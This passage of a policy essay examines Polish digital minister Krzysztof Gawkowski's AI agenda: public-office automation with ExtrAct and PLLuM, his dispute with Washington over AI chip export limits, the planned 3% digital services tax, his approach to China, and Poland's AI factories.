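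In the imaginary office where deeds take 20% of staff time, ExtrAct frees 16% of staff time, which is more than enough to give everybody the 35-hour week. Going from 40 hours to 35 cuts working time by 12.5%. The town would have to share out the work again and give up any saving on wages. A left-wing minister could easily have made this argument in Międzyzdroje, and it would have given the clerks a reason to want the system to succeed.

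Meanwhile, his ministry is automating more government work. According to an official answer to the Sejm, its draft AI policy would automate repetitive tasks in public offices and use AI in strategic sectors to raise productivity and create jobs. In August 2026 his deputy Standerski presented a legal assistant for officials that runs on PLLuM. It is supposed to find the relevant law, prepare notes with sources and help draft documents, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Prawny asystent AI dla polskich urzędników. „Musi być już precyzyjny”* (2026). The first users will include the prime minister's office and the ministries.

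A left-wing minister can reasonably want faster public offices, because people who depend on the state lose most when it is slow. Keeping clerks on work that a machine does better is also a poor way to protect those clerks. But Korgul and colleagues report that one in five Poles fears AI will lead to public-sector job cuts, and the study his ministry funded recommends retraining, dialogue with workers and secure incomes during the transition. He could act on some of that without waiting for the labour minister. His ministry finances ExtrAct, so it could offer the low price only to municipalities that first agree with their staff on how to use the time saved. Adopting the system would remain voluntary, as he promised.

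## How does he see American and Chinese power in AI?

Gawkowski treats the United States as an ally whose technology companies have become too powerful, and he thinks Poland can restrain the companies without harming the alliance. The US government made that harder to believe in January 2025, when it limited how many advanced AI chips Poland could buy, and again in June 2026, when President Donald Trump threatened tariffs over a tax that Gawkowski wants. Gawkowski has said much less about China in these disputes, and his comments have mostly been about how much its companies should pay.

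### From American spies to American companies

The full title of Gawkowski's 2018 book means "Cybercolonialism. Get to Know the World of Digital Friends and Enemies". The book covers AI in only about six pages, shortly before a passage on machine revolts.

The chapter of *Cyberkolonializm* on internet law treats American surveillance as the main threat from abroad. Gawkowski criticises Safe Harbour, an arrangement that let companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States. He calls the whole EU reckless for accepting it, because American agencies could access the data without European oversight. He has similar complaints about bank transfers and airline passenger records. He also warns about the data that private firms hold, but he plainly sympathises with Apple over its refusal in 2016 to help the FBI break into a terrorist's iPhone.

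By spring 2026 the companies had become his main concern. In *Suwerenność cyfrowa jako fundament bezpieczeństwa państwa* (2026) ("Digital sovereignty as a foundation of state security"), an essay for a Polish policy journal, he writes that global corporations control digital infrastructure, technical standards and the main channels of communication. He calls dependence on them structural, meaning that the more deeply public offices, businesses and citizens rely on their platforms, the harder it gets to keep control of data and security. He still sees the alliance with the United States as the basis of Polish security, but says corporate interests do not always match those of states, so allies will often have to cooperate while competing over regulation. He calls this an "alliance without vassalisation". Press coverage of *Niewidzialna rewolucja* does not report its argument about geopolitics,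 so the essay is a better guide to his current views.

Being in office changed his views most on the power to block websites. In 2018 he asked whether the authorities would soon be free to block "our website or our article" just because somebody disliked it. As minister he threatened to block X and backed a bill that would have let officials order the blocking of content. The two positions overlap somewhat. In 2018 he already wanted child abuse images and terrorist manuals removed, provided the law defined them precisely, and in the 2026 essay he says independent courts should have the final word in disputes over content. But the concerns he raised in *Cyberkolonializm* still give reason to question that bill.

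Digital sovereignty usually means a state's ability to run its essential digital systems without depending on foreign companies or governments. Gawkowski defines it more loosely, as the ability to choose one's own security standards, regulatory model and direction of development. He rules out isolation and technological self-sufficiency. Szomburg (2026), in *Polska wobec geopolityki siły i technodominacji*, sets a harder test by asking whether a state can control the infrastructure it relies on in a critical situation. A country could write excellent rules for a foreign cloud provider and still fail that test if the provider cut off its service.

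The essay's main weakness is that it treats the companies as separate from their government. Gawkowski insists that digital sovereignty is not directed against any state and responds to an imbalance between global companies and nation states. But in both of his disputes with Washington, the US government itself put pressure on Poland, once by rationing American technology and once to protect American companies from a tax, and rules for companies are of little use against that kind of pressure.

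### The chip limits

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published a rule meant to keep advanced AI chips away from China. These chips, known as GPUs, do the calculations that train and run large AI models. The rule divided the world into three groups. Eighteen countries could buy freely, while China, Russia and a few others faced the tightest restrictions. According to a parliamentary answer by Standerski (2025), Poland was in the middle group, with a limit of 50,000 chips for 2025 to 2027 that it could ask Washington to raise. Sixteen other EU members were in the same group, according to *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM).

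On 15 January, Gawkowski called the decision "incomprehensible" on X and told reporters that the US administration "does not understand that it has a loyal ally", according to PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025). He asked the foreign minister to act, promised to take the matter to the European Commission, and said that the US should treat all EU countries alike. It was reasonable to call the decision incomprehensible, because the day before, American diplomats had been unable to tell Polish officials what had kept Poland out of the top group.

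In those remarks, Gawkowski objected to Poland's rank but did not dispute that Washington should decide who gets the chips, or that China should go without them. Murphy and Hązła (2025), in *Chipping Away a Long-Standing Alliance*, read the wider Polish reaction similarly, as disappointment at how an ally had treated Poland more than disagreement about containing China.

The limit would not have hurt Poland at once. Government sources said in Brussels Signal's *Not such close allies* (2025) that Poland was using less than 10% of it, which means fewer than 5,000 chips. By comparison, Musk's xAI had put 100,000 into a single data centre in Memphis by the end of 2024. But the limit could have held Poland back later. Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist at the University of Warsaw whom Murphy and Hązła quote, took the rule to mean that countries like Poland "should forget about developing their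 own superintelligence".

The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect. Gawkowski welcomed this and said that the Polish government had been "actively advocating for this change in recent months", according to Polish Radio's *US to lift AI chip export restrictions for Poland and other allies* (2025). Nawrocki, then a presidential candidate, claimed the credit after meeting Trump. The Washington Times (2025), in a piece hostile to Tusk's government, accused Gawkowski of falsely calling the change the government's achievement, and cited a White House spokesman who said that Nawrocki had pressed for repeal.

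Gawkowski's government did lobby the US. Standerski's answer lists several meetings with American officials, and he told a news agency that Gawkowski had brought up the limits with Vice President JD Vance in Paris that February. But the US dropped the rule for every country on the list, and its officials said it would have held back American innovation and given allies second-class status. Gawkowski and Nawrocki probably had little to do with the decision.

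### The digital tax

Gawkowski's other dispute with Washington has lasted much longer. He wants the largest technology companies to pay a 3% tax on their Polish revenue from certain digital services. The tax would fall on companies that lead in AI, such as Google, although it is not a tax on AI itself.

Gawkowski announced the plan for a Big Tech tax on 10 March 2025. Tom Rose, Trump's choice as ambassador to Warsaw, called it "not very smart" the same day and warned that Trump "will reciprocate", according to Notes from Poland's *Incoming US ambassador warns Trump will retaliate* (2025). Gawkowski called the intervention "sick" on Radio Zet the next day, according to a Bloomberg story summarised in CEETV's *US threatens Poland over plans for Big Tech tax* (2025). Two weeks later he said he intended "to go hard" and would get the tax passed that year, according to Euronews (2025).

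He missed that deadline by a wide margin. Reuters reported in March 2026 that the government was about to start work on a bill, and the ministry published its draft on 31 July. The tax would start on 1 January 2029, after the parliamentary election due in 2027, so another government could abandon it before any company paid.

On 26 June 2026, Trump wrote that any country introducing a digital tax would immediately face a 100% tariff on everything it sold to the United States. Gawkowski responded in the tabloid Fakt, and Bugaj (2026) reported his remarks on 2 July in *Trump zapowiada uderzenie w Polskę. Jest reakcja z rządu*. He said he saw no consistency in Trump's actions, because Britain, France, Austria and Spain had digital taxes but faced no such tariffs. He said Trump might be a lobbyist for American firms, which he did not condemn, and added, "I lobby for Polish citizens."

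His examples are accurate but selective. Canada and Turkey have given in to American pressure over their digital taxes, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Polska idzie śladem Francji i Wielkiej Brytanii* (2026). Poland also has more to lose than Britain or France, because it relies more on American troops. When RMF FM asked him on 22 July to choose between the tax and a permanent US base, he said he wanted the base and that no such choice existed, so it is unclear which he would give up.

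He said the tax would come in "tomorrow" if he could push it through alone and the Left had a majority, but several ministers feared it would harm relations with the United States. The finance minister, Andrzej Domański, has defended Poland's right to set its own taxes against American threats, but The European Conservative's *Poland Pushes Digital Tax as U.S. Backlash Looms* quotes him as seeing a "very, very low chance" that this one will ever be introduced. Even if parliament passed it, Nawrocki could veto it.

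### Taxing companies he also wants to attract

Gawkowski wants the same companies to invest in Poland, and he argues that the tax will encourage them to. He said in the RMF FM interview that firms could reduce what they owe by spending on technology, digital skills, schools or new workplaces in Poland (Mokrzanowska, 2026, *Gawkowski nie odpuszcza nowego podatku*). If a company created 5,000 jobs, he would say "at last". He said he was copying Trump, who tells companies to invest at home. In the same answer he spoke of a hard fist and of holding big tech "by the throat".

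Apart from the remark about the throat, this position is consistent. Governments often tax an activity and let companies earn back part of the money by doing something useful. It is hard to make sure that companies do something they had not already planned. A company with 1 billion zł of taxable Polish revenue would owe 30 million zł. If it could deduct 30 million zł that it had already planned to spend on a data centre, Poland would collect no tax and gain no new investment.

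A deduction for investment in general is also in tension with his essay, because it covers training schemes and data centres run by foreign technology companies. These may create jobs, but they tie Polish offices and workers more closely to those companies' products, which is the structural dependence he warns about. Investment that left Polish institutions able to switch suppliers would suit his argument better, but the deduction treats both kinds alike.

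### China as taxpayer and supplier

In that interview Gawkowski said that the tax was "not anti-American" and that most of the revenue would come from Asian firms. Three days earlier a deputy digital minister had been more cautious, saying in Money.pl's *Zwrot w sprawie podatku cyfrowego. Amerykanie schodzą z celownika* (2026) that the tax would cover American companies but would also weigh heavily on Chinese platforms. Mokrzanowska's account gives no figures to support Gawkowski's stronger claim. If he is right, the tax will do less about American dominance than his rhetoric suggests. Janusz Cieszyński, a former digital affairs minister from the Law and Justice camp, warned that under the 2025 plans much of the burden could fall on Allegro, a Polish online marketplace.

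Gawkowski does not name China in his essay on sovereignty. The only foreign country he names is Ukraine. He writes at length about cyberattacks on power and water systems and about AI-made disinformation, but does not identify the attackers. He does not name the companies he discusses either, though it is easy to tell which ones he means when he moves from global platforms to transatlantic relations.

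The law gives Gawkowski a stronger power against Chinese companies than any tax. After the chip limits, an opposition deputy, Krzysztof Szczucki, asked whether Washington had rated Poland lower because it still had no law to exclude high-risk suppliers from important networks. Standerski did not answer the question, and instead described Poland's cybersecurity spending, its response teams and its work with American agencies. New cybersecurity rules took effect on 3 April 2026, after what Gawkowski calls a legislative battle of almost six years. They allow the digital affairs minister to declare a supplier high-risk, after which important institutions have to phase out its equipment. The Polish debate over this power has mostly been about Chinese manufacturers such as Huawei. In the essay, Gawkowski describes the new system in terms of common standards, clear responsibilities and sharing information,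 and does not mention suppliers.

His ministry's complaint about TikTok, which has a Chinese parent company, likewise relied on the Digital Services Act, which applies to platforms regardless of ownership. So he openly treats American power as an ally's excessive market power. The security case against Chinese technology is built into a law he now administers, but he doesn't make that case himself in the essay or the tax interviews.

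Events in November 2026 made Gawkowski's position between the two powers more awkward. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi Jinping called for cooperation on safety and for keeping the technology "under human control", according to Euronews' *Trump mówi „nie” regulacjom sztucznej inteligencji. Xi chce trzymać ją pod kontrolą* (2026). Gawkowski describes regulation as a way to restore balance, so on the narrow question of whether AI needs common rules, he is closer to Xi's words than to Trump's. But he insists on free speech and independent courts, which puts him far from the Chinese system, and Poland's security depends on Washington.

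### Polish models and public computers

To avoid dependence, Gawkowski wants to build some things at home and the rest with Europe. In the essay, he lists four pillars of sovereignty: resilient infrastructure, competent institutions, the power to set rules for platforms, and a fourth that combines AI, data centres and skilled staff. He argues that a single European state has limited influence, so common EU rules and investment strengthen national sovereignty.

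The Polish part includes the ministry's PLLuM models and "AI factories", the EU's name for supercomputing centres that support companies and researchers working on AI. In November 2024 the government announced 1 billion zł (€235 million) for AI, including a Polish language model. In January 2025 Gawkowski told parliament that Poland would "become a European leader in building AI factories", according to Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025). He said the first would be finished that year. The EU's supercomputing programme chose Poznań and Kraków as sites during 2025.

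Microsoft alone planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in the financial year that ended in June 2025, more than 300 times the Polish sum. No Polish model will match the best American ones with so much less money, and calling Poland a future leader invites an unfavourable comparison. Szomburg says medium-sized countries like Poland lack scale and face too much pressure.

The better defence of PLLuM is that it can be useful without outperforming its rivals. A public office needs a model that writes good Polish, finds the right regulation and keeps citizens' data on servers the state controls. A modest model can do much of that, as ExtrAct does for property deeds. This defence also fits Gawkowski's view that sovereignty is not self-sufficiency. It works less well for cybersecurity, where attackers will use the strongest models they can get and a state limited to weaker ones would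 be at a disadvantage.

Even the modest version depends on foreign technology. The developers of PLLuM built the largest model in its first public release, in February 2025, on Llama, which the American company Meta lets others download and adapt. Public AI centres also depend on American-designed chips. But Meta cannot switch off a copy running on a Polish server, and an export limit does not remove chips already installed. If relations with Washington broke down, Poland could therefore keep its existing services running, but it would have trouble replacing them with better ones.
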